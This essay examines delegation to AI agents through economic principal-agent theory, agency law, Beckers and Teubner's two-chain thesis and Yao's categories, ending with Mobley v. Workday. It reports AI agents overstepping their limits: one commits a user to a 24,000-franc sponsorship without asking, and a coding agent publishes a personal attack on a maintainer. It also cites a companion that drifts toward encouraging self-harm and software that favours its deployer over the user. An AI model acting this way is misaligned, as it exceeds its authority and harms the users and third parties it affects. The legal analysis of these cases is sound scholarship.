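# Delegating Tasks to Algorithms: Principals, Agents and Liability for Autonomous Action

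## What are a principal, an agent and a delegated task?

A person or organisation delegates a task by handing it to another, along with some freedom to decide how to do it. The principal is the party on whose behalf the task is done, and the agent is whoever or whatever does it. Lawyers, estate agents, company directors and shop assistants all work under some version of this arrangement. Economists and legal scholars have each built a theory of it with humans and their organisations in mind, but software now does some of the same work. The legal scholars Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner argue that someone who delegates to an algorithm may start two courses of action, their own and the algorithm's, and takes on the risk of decisions they can no longer control. They take their main terms from the older theories, but those terms have different meanings in economics and law.

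Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine a person who asks a piece of software to plan and book two weeks in Bora Bora, with some beach time and some "cool experiences". Within an hour she has an itinerary, confirmed bookings and a charge on her card. She specified the destination and the length of the stay, but the software decided the flights, the hotel, the price and the cancellation terms. A delegated task nearly always leaves some decisions like these to whoever carries it out. The industry calls such software an AI agent, meaning a program built on an AI model that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal. The name does not settle whether the program is an agent in law.

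The traveller is the user, who gives the system its task. The developer is the company that built the system, and the deployer is the company that put it into service, perhaps a travel site that rents a model from the developer. Third parties are those who did not choose the software but are affected by the bookings, such as the hotel or a companion travelling on the same ticket. One business can be both deployer and user, like the retailer in an example from Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026). The retailer relies on an AI system to forecast Christmas demand, the forecast is far too low, and the retailer loses millions in sales. The loss might fall on the retailer, the supplier of the application or the developer of the underlying model, and the contracts between them may decide which.

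### The economist's version: diverging interests and unequal information

Economists treat the principal-agent relationship mainly as a problem. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) defined it as a contract under which one or more persons engage another to perform a service that involves delegating some decision-making authority. If both sides look after their own interests, the agent will not always choose what the principal would have chosen. The principal can spend money on monitoring, which includes setting budget limits and operating rules as well as watching the agent. The agent can spend money on bonding, for example by guaranteeing compensation if things go badly. The residual loss is what the principal still loses because the agent chooses differently. Agency costs are the sum of monitoring spending, bonding spending and the residual loss.

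Suppose the traveller hires a human travel agent instead. She spends an evening checking his quotes (monitoring), he pays into a compensation scheme for stranded customers (bonding), and the hotel he books is still a little worse than the one she would have found herself (residual loss). She could reduce that loss by checking for a week, but at some point the improvement would not be worth another hour of her time.

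The problem persists because the agent knows things that the principal does not. These include hidden information, such as which hotels pay him a commission, and hidden action, such as whether he compared forty hotels or took the first on the list. In *How to regulate algorithmic decision-making*, Krafft, Zweig and König add hidden qualities, such as incompetence or an undisclosed aim, and find all of these in the systems that score and classify people. A loan applicant may not know what the scoring system optimises, what data it uses or how it reached its result. They also caution that the system alone is not, strictly speaking, the agent, and has to be considered together with the people who commission, design and run it.

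Moral hazard is economists' term for the problems that hidden action causes. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, traced it to people's inability to write workable contracts about actions they cannot observe. If the traveller could see how hard the agent worked, she could pay him for hard work and penalise anything less. She sees only how the trip turned out, so she has to pay him by result, and results depend partly on luck.

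Some invented numbers show what this does to his pay. Hard work costs the travel agent 10, counting his time and trouble in money, and raises the chance of a successful trip from 0.5 to 0.8. Under a flat fee he earns the same either way, so he saves himself the 10. Now the traveller promises a bonus *B* if the trip succeeds. Hard work brings him 0.8*B* − 10 on average, and slacking brings him 0.5*B*. Hard work is worth his while when

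0.8*B* − 10 ≥ 0.5*B*, that is, when *B* ≥ 10 / 0.3, or about 33.

The bonus has to be more than three times the cost of the effort, because the effort raises the chance of earning it by only 0.3. At the minimum bonus he collects about 26.7 on average, which is 16.7 more than his effort costs him. If he also draws a flat fee, the traveller can cut it by 16.7 and be no worse off than if she had watched him work. If there is no fee to cut, she bears that extra expense. If she could see his effort, it would be worth paying for whenever she valued the trip's success above 33. With hidden effort and no fee to cut, she should pay for it only if success is worth about 89 to her, since the extra 0.3 chance of success must now cover the whole 26.7.

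That calculation assumes that the agent does not mind risk. Most people do, as Holmström (2016) emphasises in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, and the principal has to compensate them for the risk that variable pay creates. The travel agent who works hard still loses his bonus one time in five. Holmström argues that pay should depend on how strong the evidence is about what the agent did. A success is 1.6 times as likely after hard work as after slacking (0.8 against 0.5), and a failure only 0.4 times as likely (0.2 against 0.5), so the contract should reward success and penalise failure. By the same reasoning, the contract should include further evidence only if it reveals more about what the agent did. News that a storm closed the airport should be included because it helps to distinguish bad luck from slack work.

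Even the best contract of this kind recovers only part of the loss. In Holmström's 1979 paper, the agent is a repairman whose effort determines a machine's expected running time before it breaks down. With the numbers Holmström chose, the repairman makes half as much effort when it is hidden as when it can be observed, and the machine's expected running time also falls by half.

The arithmetic applies only to an agent who dislikes the work and wants the money. Desai and Riedl note that software is not aware of penalties the way a human is. But the arithmetic can apply to the firms that develop and deploy the software, since they can save money by testing less, much as the travel agent can save effort by comparing fewer hotels.

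### The lawyer's version: assent, acting for another, and control

Under the standard American definition, in section 1.01 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an agency relationship arises when one person, the principal, shows assent to another, the agent, acting "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control", and the agent agrees to do so. The Institute is a private body of lawyers, judges and academics. Its Restatement is a systematic summary of judge-made law, not a statute, but courts use it. A federal appeals court applied it as the federal common law of agency in a dispute over advertising text messages, according to the Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third, Agency*.

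The definition contains nothing about diverging interests. A perfectly devoted agent is still an agent in law, although she would leave an economist with little to study. Nor does it require a contract, as Jensen and Meckling's does. Kleinberger (2011), in *Agency, Partnerships, and LLCs*, a textbook for law students, explains that an unpaid agent is an agent all the same, so a friend who books the hotel as a favour can qualify. Courts judge assent by outward signs, and private intentions do not count. Kleinberger's example is Henry II, who wished aloud that somebody would rid him of Thomas Becket. Four barons reasonably took this as a request, and on Kleinberger's analysis they killed the archbishop as the king's agents, whatever Henry had meant. (Whether software can assent to anything is disputed.)

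Control here means a right to control. The principal must remain able to assess the work, give instructions and end the relationship, but need not watch the agent work.

Kleinberger also warns that "is X an agent of Y?" is usually a bad question, because it leaves out the purpose of asking. In *Great Expectations*, the lawyer Jaggers gives Pip £500 from an unnamed benefactor but refuses to carry Pip's thanks back. Jaggers seems to be the benefactor's agent for delivering money, but not for receiving messages.

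Computer scientists use "agent" to mean a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them towards an objective. According to Desai and Riedl, an agent in this sense is a tool that adds to its user's capacity, while an agent in law extends the principal's legal personality.

### Authority and duties

An agent in law can make contracts that the principal must then perform. How far that power goes depends on the agent's authority. An agent has actual authority to do what she reasonably believes, from the principal's words and conduct, that the principal wants done. Some of this authority is implied, since nobody can spell out every step. Desai and Riedl describe an assistant who learns at three in the afternoon that an urgent document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. Her boss picks up the phone before she can ask anything. She chooses a courier that charges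 $150, although others charge $100 and $75. She has probably stayed within her authority, because the document was urgent and her boss said nothing about cost. According to *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025), an agent who spends $150 when the principal has set a limit of $100 may have to pay the extra $50 herself.

Apparent authority protects outsiders. It exists when something the principal said or did leads a third party to reasonably believe that the agent has authority. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) contrasts this with actual authority, which rests on the agent's own reasonable belief. Suppose the traveller tells a hotel that her assistant handles all her bookings, then privately tells him to spend no more than 200 a night. He takes a room at 300. He has broken his instructions, but the hotel can still hold her to the booking. If the hotel had only the assistant's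 word that he spoke for her, it could not rely on apparent authority. Even if she dismissed him, his apparent authority would last for as long as the hotel could reasonably go on believing in it.

The agent's duties to the principal are fiduciary, meaning that the agent must put the principal's interests ahead of her own. The main duty is loyalty. In one example from Riedl and Desai, an agent is sent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 and finds them for $9,000. She may not charge the principal $10,000 and keep the difference. They also imagine shopping software that finds an item at $425 and at $450 and picks the $450 offer because the company that deployed the software has a deal with the seller. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty, unless the principal knew the material facts and consented. Agents also have a duty of care, which requires the "care, competence, and diligence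 normally exercised by agents in similar circumstances", and more from an agent with special skills. An agent must also obey lawful instructions.

The duty of loyalty partly serves the same purpose as the travel agent's bonus. No principal can list every temptation in advance, so the law forbids the agent to profit from gaps in her instructions, and a court can make her hand over what she gained.

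### Liability, accountability and blame

When a delegated task goes wrong, people who ask who is responsible may be asking about liability, accountability or moral responsibility. Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to bear a penalty. Accountability is a duty to explain and justify one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Krafft and colleagues stress the consequences, without which transparency achieves little. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, and philosophers usually tie it to what a person knew and could control. A person or firm can bear one of these without bearing all three. A delivery firm may have to pay for a crash that its managers did everything to prevent. A minister may have to explain a failed computer system to parliament without owing anyone compensation, and a user who ignored a plain warning may deserve blame even if no court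 would hold him liable.

Liability itself comes in several forms, which differ in what the injured person has to prove. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) sets out the American versions:

- **Negligence** is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The claimant must normally prove a duty of care, a breach of it, an injury that the law recognises, and a sufficiently direct causal link between the breach and the injury.
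- **Vicarious liability** makes one party pay for another's wrong because of the relationship between them, without any fault of its own. The usual case is an employer whose employee causes a crash while driving on company business. Many agents are not employees in this sense, because the Restatement reserves the term for agents whose principal controls, or has the right to control, the manner and means of their work.
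- **Strict liability** is liability for harm without proof that anyone was at fault.
- **Product liability** is a producer's liability for harm caused by a defect in its product. In the American version a commercial seller can be liable too, and the injured person must prove the defect but not carelessness.

English lawyers start from much the same list. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* summarises a July 2026 statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a body set up to give guidance on law and technology. The statement applies negligence, vicarious liability, product liability and other established grounds to harm from AI.

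American courts are also less willing to hear negligence claims for purely financial losses than for injury or damaged property. A traveller whose software books the wrong fortnight has lost only money, so her contract with the booking company may be more useful to her than a negligence claim.

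## When does delegating a task create two chains of action?

A traveller decides to let software book her holiday, and the software then chooses her hotel. In *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct*, Beckers and Teubner (2023) argue that a principal-agent relationship emerges when delegation creates "two autonomous but interdependent chains of action". Many delegated tasks create only one chain, and the software is then just a tool. They call the two-chain arrangement digital assistance, because the algorithm acts on behalf of a person or organisation. Their book, *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), distinguishes this arrangement from human-machine associations and from networks of interconnected algorithms, where nobody can say which person or algorithm acted.

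### Two, autonomous and interdependent

A chain of action is a connected series of decisions and acts that people can attribute to one actor. Beckers and Teubner do not define the phrase word by word, but their argument suggests this meaning.

Delegating a task creates a second chain of action only if the principal leaves a decision open and someone or something else makes it. The traveller asked for a fortnight in Bora Bora but did not choose between the hotel on the beach and the cheaper one behind it. A washing machine goes through dozens of steps, but they don't form a second chain, because its manufacturer fixed their order and its owner chose the programme.

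The chains are autonomous if neither determines the content of the other. The traveller herself decides whether to set a budget, change her mind or cancel, and the software picks the hotel without a further decision from her. This kind of autonomy does not require free will, or even much freedom, so a human travel agent who works to a strict budget has it too.

The chains also depend on each other. The software books nothing until the traveller asks, and the hotel treats the booking as hers because the software makes it for her. Beckers and Teubner call this power to act in someone else's place *potestas vicaria*. The traveller also depends on the software, because she gets the holiday it booked and must accept its choices or try to undo them. Two strangers who reserve rooms in the same hotel also produce two chains of action, but these are independent because neither stranger is acting for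 the other.

Beckers and Teubner cite Krafft and colleagues in support of their claim, but the source does not fully support it, because Krafft and colleagues do not regard the system alone as the agent. In their view, there may well be two chains, but the second belongs to the people and firms behind the software, and the software is part of their equipment.

### Teubner's test of autonomy

Beckers and Teubner's thesis needs some way of telling when software decides and when it merely executes. Teubner (2019), in *Digitale Rechtssubjekte*, a summary of an article he had published in 2018, holds that software acts autonomously in the legal sense when it meets three conditions:

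1. Its programming requires it to choose between alternatives.
2. It has to make the choice by optimising several criteria.
3. A programmer can neither explain its behaviour afterwards nor predict it, and can only correct it after the event.

Teubner calls this decision under uncertainty. A calculator fails the first condition, because a sum has only one right answer. A lottery machine's output is unpredictable, but the machine weighs no criteria. A simple route planner weighs journey time against distance and tolls, but it fails the third condition because its programmer can work out why it chose the motorway. Software that has learned from data, instead of following written rules, is more likely to meet all three. *The Problem of Autonomy* (2020) also distinguishes automated from autonomous activities, and observes that many vehicles have automated functions. Cruise control, for example,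 holds a speed that the driver has chosen.

Teubner deliberately sets a low threshold. He does not require software to have intelligence, feelings or self-awareness, or even to be able to teach itself. He argues that if the purpose is to compensate people for losses, the law should not wait for programs that only the software itself can correct.

Teubner's *Digital Personhood*, a short English version of the argument, adds that autonomous software agents pursue their own goals. This is odd for an assistant, whose goals come from its principal. It makes more sense if the software's own goals are intermediate ones, such as finding someone who can offer a cheaper room. Beckers and Teubner later treat software that acts in its own interest as a separate category and a possible future development.

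The third condition is hard to apply because it depends on what programmers know. If engineers learned to explain why a model preferred one hotel to another, the model would no longer be autonomous under this test, even if it still chose hotels in exactly the same way. It is also unclear what counts as prediction, since a developer may know from testing that its software overspends in one run out of a hundred but not know which run.

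Whether delegation creates one chain of action or two can depend on how a single price level was set, as in Beckers and Teubner's own example of digital assistance. Samathur Li, a Hong Kong investor, sued a broker over the failures of a computer called K1, which searched online sources for signs of investors' mood and used them to predict the prices of US stock futures. On 14 February 2018 Li lost more than $20 million because of a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell once a price falls to a set level. Beckers and Teubner treat the order as the algorithm's decision. But once somebody has set the level, the order is mechanical. If the broker's staff set the level, K1 executed their decision and there was one chain. If K1 chose it by weighing the risk of a larger loss against the chance of a recovery, there is a much better case for two.

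### From dangerous objects to other people's decisions

Teubner's test describes software, but Beckers and Teubner do not think technical properties alone can make software an actor, and they rely on sociology to explain how it becomes one.

Sociologists use the term "attribution of action" for how people decide which events are actions and whose actions they are. When a bank turns down a loan, the applicant says that the bank refused her, although one employee typed the letter and others wrote the lending rules. Teubner adopts the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's idea that an organisation is a chain of messages rather than a group of people. Some of these messages describe the organisation as a unit, and people treat other messages as its acts. Teubner argues that software can become an actor in much the same way. If people understand a program's reply as a message that contains information,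 and respond to it as such, they are communicating with the program. On this account, they need not suppose that the program has a mind, just as they do not suppose that a bank has one.

Teubner (2018), in *Digitale Rechtssubjekte*, concludes that such attribution has already made software agents "non-human members of society". This claim about how people behave could be tested by studying how they deal with software, but Teubner argues for it mainly from social theory.

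Beckers and Teubner call an algorithm in this position an actant, the French sociologist Bruno Latour's word for anything, human or not, that makes a difference to what others do. A speed bump is an actant because drivers slow down for it. The two-chain thesis needs a narrower concept, since a speed bump makes no decisions. *Kommunikationsadressen als digitale Rechtssubjekte* (Bora 2019), a sociologist's reply to Teubner, reports a related complaint by the sociologist Florian Muhle that Latour's theory depends on the idea of an actor but gives that idea no content.

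Double contingency is a situation in which each side's conduct depends on what it expects of the other, and either side could act differently. Two people who meet in a narrow corridor are in this situation. A buyer at a vending machine is not, because the price stays the same whatever she does. But if she haggles with pricing software, she adjusts her offers to what she thinks it will accept, and it adjusts its price in response. According to Beckers and Teubner, such exchanges give the algorithm a social identity and a limited capacity to act.

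Once people treat software as an actor, they also see its risks differently. A machine is dangerous because it may cause harm, as when a boiler explodes, while a person is risky because she may decide badly or unexpectedly. Beckers and Teubner argue that digital assistance replaces the first kind of risk with the second. If the traveller's laptop overheats and burns her desk, a dangerous object has harmed her, but if her booking software reserves a non-refundable suite she cannot afford, without malfunctioning in the ordinary sense, her complaint is about a decision.

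The autonomy risk is the risk of a decision that turns out to be wrong and that the principal neither made nor could control. In a review of the 2021 book, García-Micó describes it more narrowly, as the risk of a decision that goes beyond the principal's instructions. But software can also do damage without exceeding its instructions. For example, an investor who gives a program full discretion to trade has authorised nearly every trade it makes, including those that cause him heavy losses.

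### The Davos case

In March 2026 the *New York Times* reported on Sebastian Heyneman, who had asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking opportunity, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While Heyneman slept, the agent agreed on his behalf to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. Yao (2026) uses the case in *Acting with AI* to work out how courts should divide responsibility between users and developers.

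| Stage | Heyneman's chain | The agent's chain |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Wants to take part in the Davos meeting; asks for a speaking slot or meetings | Starts on the task |
| Overnight | Sleeps | Contacts people connected with the event; negotiates with a Swiss businessman |
| **The chains part** | Has asked for access, and has not agreed to a large payment | Agrees to a sponsorship of 24,000 francs |
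| After he wakes | Says that he cannot pay | Its commitment still stands in the organisers' eyes |
| Outcome | Faces a threat of exclusion; pays nearly 4,000 euros to attend | None reported |

The second chain had already started when the agent sent its first message. Heyneman had not decided whom it should contact or what it should offer them, so the agent was making those decisions itself. There would still have been two chains if it had secured a free speaking slot by morning, a result that would probably have delighted him. Up to that point the agent was filling in details of a plan he had endorsed, but the chains diverged when it agreed to pay, because it was then pursuing his aim in a way he had not endorsed.

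Beckers and Teubner call this "perverse instantiation", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An algorithm achieves the goal a person set, but by means that violate the person's intentions. The sponsorship might well have got Heyneman into Davos.

The case also shows how the chains depend on each other. The agent's promise interested the organisers because it appeared to commit Heyneman, and by the time he woke up he could no longer simply ask for a slot. He had to get out of a deal first. (Whether the deal bound him in law is a separate question.)

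Teubner's test fits the case reasonably well. The agent had alternatives at every step, and a programmer could hardly have predicted this particular sponsorship. The condition about optimising several criteria fits less closely. It suggests software with a list of aims and a weight for each, such as points added for a speaking slot and points deducted for every thousand francs spent. An agent built on a language model does not usually work from such a list. The agent in this case may have given the cost too little weight, or none.

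If Heyneman had used a calculator to convert 24,000 francs into dollars, there would have been only one chain of action. Even if the calculator had given him the wrong answer, he would still have decided whether to pay, and his complaint would have been about a defective product.

Software that only drafts an email is a more revealing comparison. Suppose the same model had written an email to the businessman accepting the sponsorship but left it for Heyneman to approve, and he had read and deleted it in the morning. The model would have chosen between alternatives just as unpredictably as the agent did, so it would also have passed Teubner's test. But nobody outside would have received a promise, and there would have been only one chain of action, Heyneman's, running from the request to the deletion.

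So the second chain arises only if the software is autonomous and its decision takes effect without a further decision by the principal. Beckers and Teubner come close to this second requirement when they require the delegation itself to call for autonomous decisions, but Teubner's three conditions leave it out. Approval counts as a further decision only if the principal actually reviews what he approves. A user who approves two hundred drafts at a time without opening them makes few of the decisions himself.

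### Yao's alternative

Yao starts from the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of planning, in which an intention is part of a plan and a plan shapes later choices. For example, someone who intends to catch the eight o'clock train cannot sensibly also plan to be at a concert across town at eight.

Bratman extended the theory to people who act together, and Yao draws five conditions from his account. Suppose Heyneman had hired a human assistant. Both would intend to get him to Davos together. Their detailed plans would be compatible, so the assistant would not plan to spend money that Heyneman did not plan to provide. Each would respond to what the other did and would keep going as long as the other did. Both would know all this about each other.

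Yao does not think current AI systems meet these conditions, because they do not form shared intentions or take on commitments. But they break goals into steps, respond to corrections and keep track of earlier conversations, which resembles shared intention and commitment enough that users treat them as partners and relax. This causes problems when a user believes in a shared plan that the software is not following.

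From this Yao derives three categories:

- **Tool use**: the human keeps step-by-step control and decides what to do with each result, as with a calculator or a text editor.
- **Joint planning**: the human and the system each contribute part of a plan. Usually the human sets the aim and the system works out how to achieve it, but it can also be the system that recommends a course and the human who carries it out.
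- **Autonomous drift**: the system changes its own intermediate goals, or starts doing something new, without checking with the user, and leaves any plan that the user could reasonably be said to have endorsed.

The categories apply to stages of an interaction rather than to whole incidents. Yao would have a court classify a harmful step by answering four questions from the log, the timestamped record of what the user and the system did. Did a human set an overall aim? Do the recorded subgoals and actions connect that aim to the harmful step as means to an end? Did the step fall within the system's permissions? And did the system take a high-risk step, such as one that was irreversible or had legal consequences, without asking for confirmation?

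In the Davos case, Heyneman set an aim, and buying a sponsorship is a recognisable way of getting into a conference. A general request for meetings did not, in Yao's view, authorise a five-figure payment, and the agent did not ask for confirmation. Yao therefore classes the step as joint planning with an unauthorised means, if the log records that the agent chose the sponsorship as a route to Davos. It would have been drift if the agent had pursued a new aim that Heyneman had never seen. The missing confirmation affects responsibility but does not turn joint planning into drift.

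Yao's main example of drift is a scenario based on lawsuits against Character Technologies, which offers AI companions. Over many conversations, a companion moves towards encouraging a vulnerable user to harm himself, although nobody asked it to and nothing in the record connects this to any of his aims.

A case from February 2026 fits different categories at different stages. A software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its contribution. The agent's operator had given it wide freedom to find bugs, propose fixes and blog about its work, and reportedly did not review the post. Yao treats the original delegation as joint planning and writing the attack as a move towards drift. Publishing the attack raises a design question, because the software let the agent take a step with legal consequences without anyone's approval.

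Yao's categories and the two-chain thesis agree about calculators and, broadly, about Davos, but they differ when a human carries out what the software suggests. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. Yao classes this as joint planning, with the humans following the system. But if a second chain of action requires a decision that takes effect on its own, the brief was entirely the lawyers' act, because they filed it, even though ChatGPT's output had misled them.

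Drift creates the opposite difficulty. Beckers and Teubner require the two chains to be interdependent, but an agent that has abandoned its user's aim depends on the user for little beyond an account and permissions. Beckers and Teubner do not say how far software can depart from that aim before it stops acting for its principal. Yao does draw a line and holds that the user is no longer liable for what the software does beyond it, so a great deal of money could depend on where the line lies.

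Yao's test has weaknesses too. It relies on logs, and the firm that controls them often stands to lose the case. Yao would let courts draw conclusions against a firm whose records are missing or incomplete. Yao also acknowledges that nobody has yet checked the categories against actual judgments. And almost any step can look like a means to an end if the agent is given an aim as vague as "raise my profile".

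### Is unpredictability enough?

The legal scholar Marietta Auer thinks Teubner's argument fails before it establishes a second chain of action. In *Rechtsfähige Softwareagenten*, Auer (2019) objects that unpredictable choice is a technical risk like those in construction planning and road traffic. In private law, autonomy means the capacity to take responsibility for arranging one's own affairs, for instance by making contracts. Auer does not see how anyone could infer this capacity from unpredictable choice.

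Part of this objection does not apply to Teubner's position. He requires a choice between alternatives and several criteria to optimise, as well as unpredictability. A gust of wind that brings down scaffolding is unpredictable, but nobody delegated a decision to it. Auer also describes the decisions as impossible to correct afterwards, whereas under Teubner's condition programmers can still correct the software's behaviour but can do nothing more.

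She is still right, however, on the larger point that software could meet all three conditions without being autonomous in the sense used in private law. Teubner would reply that he is asking when delegating decisions leaves a gap in responsibility that the law has to fill, not whether software is really autonomous. A minimal test may be enough for that purpose. This makes the test more defensible, but it also means the law would be treating software as an actor because doing so is useful, rather than because the test had shown it to be one.

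Auer also doubts that the relationship is really one between principal and agent. She argues that the rules on representation exist to reduce the conflict between the two by giving the agent suitable incentives. The prospect of liability restrains a human agent from exceeding her authority, but software has nothing to lose. Auer asks why anyone would threaten software with liability when they could program it to stay within its authority. In 2019, she thought this should not be very difficult for software as intelligent as Teubner imagined.

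The Davos agent is evidence against that last remark, since it was capable enough to negotiate a sponsorship and still exceeded its instructions. But Auer is right that a threat of liability would not have helped. A spending limit the software could not override would have helped, and Yao recommends such limits, along with mandatory confirmation of major commitments. These controls work much like the restrictions a firm puts on a junior employee's company card. They remove the opportunity to exceed instructions but don't give the software an incentive to follow them.

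### Is autonomy a matter of degree?

Teubner thinks delegating a task to an algorithm can create two chains of action. He treats autonomy as a matter of degree and leaves each discipline to set its own threshold. In law, the threshold is making decisions under uncertainty.

Auer rejects the idea that software's abilities rise steadily until they reach a threshold at which it becomes legally autonomous. She sees no reason why cognitive and emotional abilities should converge on such a point. Bora, who is otherwise sympathetic to Teubner, prefers to speak of modalities of autonomy rather than degrees, because talk of degrees conceals problems with the scale.

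No single scale can rank programs by both capability and freedom to act. A program that can plan an entire company's travel but must ask before every purchase is far more capable than one that can buy any flight for up to £200 without asking, but it has less freedom to act.

Freedom to act matters more for counting chains of action. Some coding tools already let users adjust that freedom. Yao describes how Anthropic's Claude Code may require approval before it edits files, runs commands or makes network requests. If a user turns those approvals off, the software can complete a series of acts without further decisions from her, although the underlying model is the same. Yao treats this choice as a new stage in the interaction, in which the user knowingly gives up some control.

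The question must therefore be answered separately for each decision. An agent may choose hotels freely, ask before paying and have no access to the traveller's email. Its capability can be a matter of degree, but one can usually establish whether a particular decision took effect before the principal had a say.

### Facts or description?

According to *Three Liability Regimes for Artificial Intelligence*, the prevailing view among lawyers is that a computer's behaviour is nothing but the behaviour of the humans behind it. On this view, Heyneman made an offer to the organisers through an unusually unreliable instrument, so the only chain of action was his.

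Gruber suggests another description in *Legal Subjects and Partial Legal Subjects*, where the actors in chains of effects are ensembles of people and things. People sometimes represent the artificial parts of these ensembles as independent agents. Heyneman and his software might then form a single actor with two very different components.

The log of that night would be the same under each of these descriptions, so we cannot use it to tell which is right. Beckers and Teubner (2024) largely accept this. In *Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme*, the revised German edition of their book, they write that algorithms as technical artefacts do not yet have the properties of actors, and that their social status depends on how people take up what the technology offers. They use the term "socio-digital institution" for cases where expectations about an algorithm's behaviour have become stable and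 widely shared, and digital assistance is one example.

This makes the thesis nearly circular. A principal-agent relationship emerges if there are two chains of action. A chain of action needs an actor, and software becomes an actor when people treat it as one, which they do within the institution of digital assistance. But digital assistance is itself a principal-agent relationship. The thesis therefore gives someone who denies that software acts no reason to change her mind. It works better as a description of what people already do when they deal with software as somebody's representative.

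Even then, people may disagree about what they are dealing with. Bora suggests looking at words such as "I" and "my", whose reference changes with the speaker. He argues that software can become an author in its own right if it takes its turn in a conversation so that these words come to refer to it. Suppose the Swiss businessman received a message reading "I am happy to confirm the sponsorship". If he knew he was dealing with an AI agent, he might have seen two parties, a client and a representative. If he thought Heyneman was writing, he would have seen one. Heyneman was asleep in either case, and his control over the message was the same.

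This is a serious difficulty for any account that depends entirely on attribution. Beckers and Teubner care about the second chain mainly because of the risk, and Heyneman faced that risk whatever the businessman believed, because the businessman had left the terms open, the software settled them, and others could rely on the result before he woke up. Nobody finds a second chain in the use of a calculator because, without facts like these, no description could plausibly produce one.

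The legal conclusion does not follow from the facts alone either. Auer points out that communities of plants and animals are also complex systems, and would qualify too if every such system had to be a legal person. She adds that if the law must recognise new persons, she would prefer forests and ponds. Beckers and Teubner believe that software needs partial legal capacity before it can fill the agent's role in law. One can accept that the Davos agent made a decision Heyneman did not make and still reject granting software that capacity.

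## Can software be an agent in law?

Under the American Restatement, software cannot be an agent, however capable it is, because an agent has to be a person. Section 1.04 limits persons to individuals, governmental bodies, and organisations or other entities with the legal capacity to hold rights and incur obligations. Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, examines comment e on that section, under which a computer program is "not capable of acting as a principal or an agent". The comment classes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", which puts them in the same category as dogs. (The notes to the comment cite one case in which a dog counted as a dangerous weapon in an armed robbery, and another in which a dog could not be sued.)

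However, the comment describes programs "at present", and the Restatement dates from 2006. Powell argues that its drafters had in mind programs that follow fixed instructions. They relied on an article by Joseph Sommer, who argued that a machine cannot be an agent because it owes no duties, has no will of its own, cannot be sued and has no interests. A legislature could remove two of these obstacles by passing a statute that imposes duties on machines and allows them to be sued. The Restatement allows for this, because whether anything other than an individual can act as an agent depends on the law that made it a person. For example, a Delaware company can be an agent because Delaware's company law allows it.

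### Assent, acting for another, and control

Even without the requirement of personhood, software would have trouble meeting the rest of the American Law Institute's definition, although the principal's assent is easy to find. In *Algorithm as Agent*, Chang (2026) thinks an employer shows assent by signing a contract with a screening company and uploading job postings, and the traveller who asks software to book her holiday does much the same.

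The agent's assent is harder to establish. Riedl and Desai stress that a human agent, unlike software, agrees to be under the principal's control. Under the Restatement, however, an agent can assent by starting the work, without telling the principal. Booking software that begins to compare flights gives the same outward sign of assent as a travel agent who does so. The travel agent can turn down the job, and software may refuse some requests too. But by starting work, the travel agent takes on duties that a court can enforce, and the software does not.

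The traveller usually has the right of control that the definition requires, since she can give the software new instructions or stop it. But Cheong, Hua and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that she cannot see or change the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or the deployer's standing instructions. She cannot inspect a human travel agent's mind either, but another company can change the software overnight, which it could not do to a person.

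If the software is not the user's agent, a company may be. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of the same paper, shows that this depends on the arrangement. If someone asks ChatGPT only to look up cheap flights, no one is an agent, because no third party is affected. If a passenger books through an airline's own AI agent, she is at best the third party, even though the software follows her wishes. If a new author hires LitAI, an imaginary literary agency whose software pitches her book to hundreds of publishers, LitAI is her agent.

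### *Mobley v. Workday*

An American court has been considering an arrangement like LitAI's. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday but not the employers. Title VII, the main federal statute against discrimination at work, covers employers and "any agent" of an employer, as do the statutes on age and disability. Mobley argued that Workday was such an agent.

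In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but let him pursue claims of disparate impact, in which a seemingly neutral practice falls more heavily on one group. She read the complaint as alleging that the software took part in hiring decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, rather than applying employers' criteria "in a rote way". She found nothing in the anti-discrimination statutes that distinguishes delegating to an automated agent from delegating to a live one. The possible agent was still Workday, a company with assets and lawyers, rather than the software it used to do the work.

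In May 2025 Lin allowed the age claim to go forward as a nationwide collective action. Workday had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. That July she extended the action to features of HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired in 2024. By 27 March 2026 Mobley had filed a third amended complaint, and Workday had asked for an early appeal on whether job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the age statute. These rulings settled which claims could go ahead, but not whether Workday was in fact the employers' agent.

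The answer may depend on control. Title VII does not define "agent", so Chang argues that courts must use the common-law meaning, which the Restatement sets out. Employers cannot inspect Workday's decision rules or supervise them as they run, but they can end the contract, switch features off, audit the results and override individual rejections. Chang considers this enough control. According to the Restatement's comments, someone can be an agent even if the principal has no right to control her professional judgement, and a principal who never uses a right of control still has it. A federal appeals court has described the control needed for agency as "minimal", compared with the much more intrusive control that makes an agent an employee.

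Chang then asks how much of the decision the employer has handed over:

| What the company supplies | Is it the employer's agent, on Chang's test? |
|---|---|
| A database of candidates without scores or filters | No |
| Software that rejects applicants before anyone opens their files | Yes |
| Recommendations that recruiters review | Yes, if recruiters almost never depart from them |
| A published model that the employer runs itself | No, because the employer has delegated nothing to the publisher |

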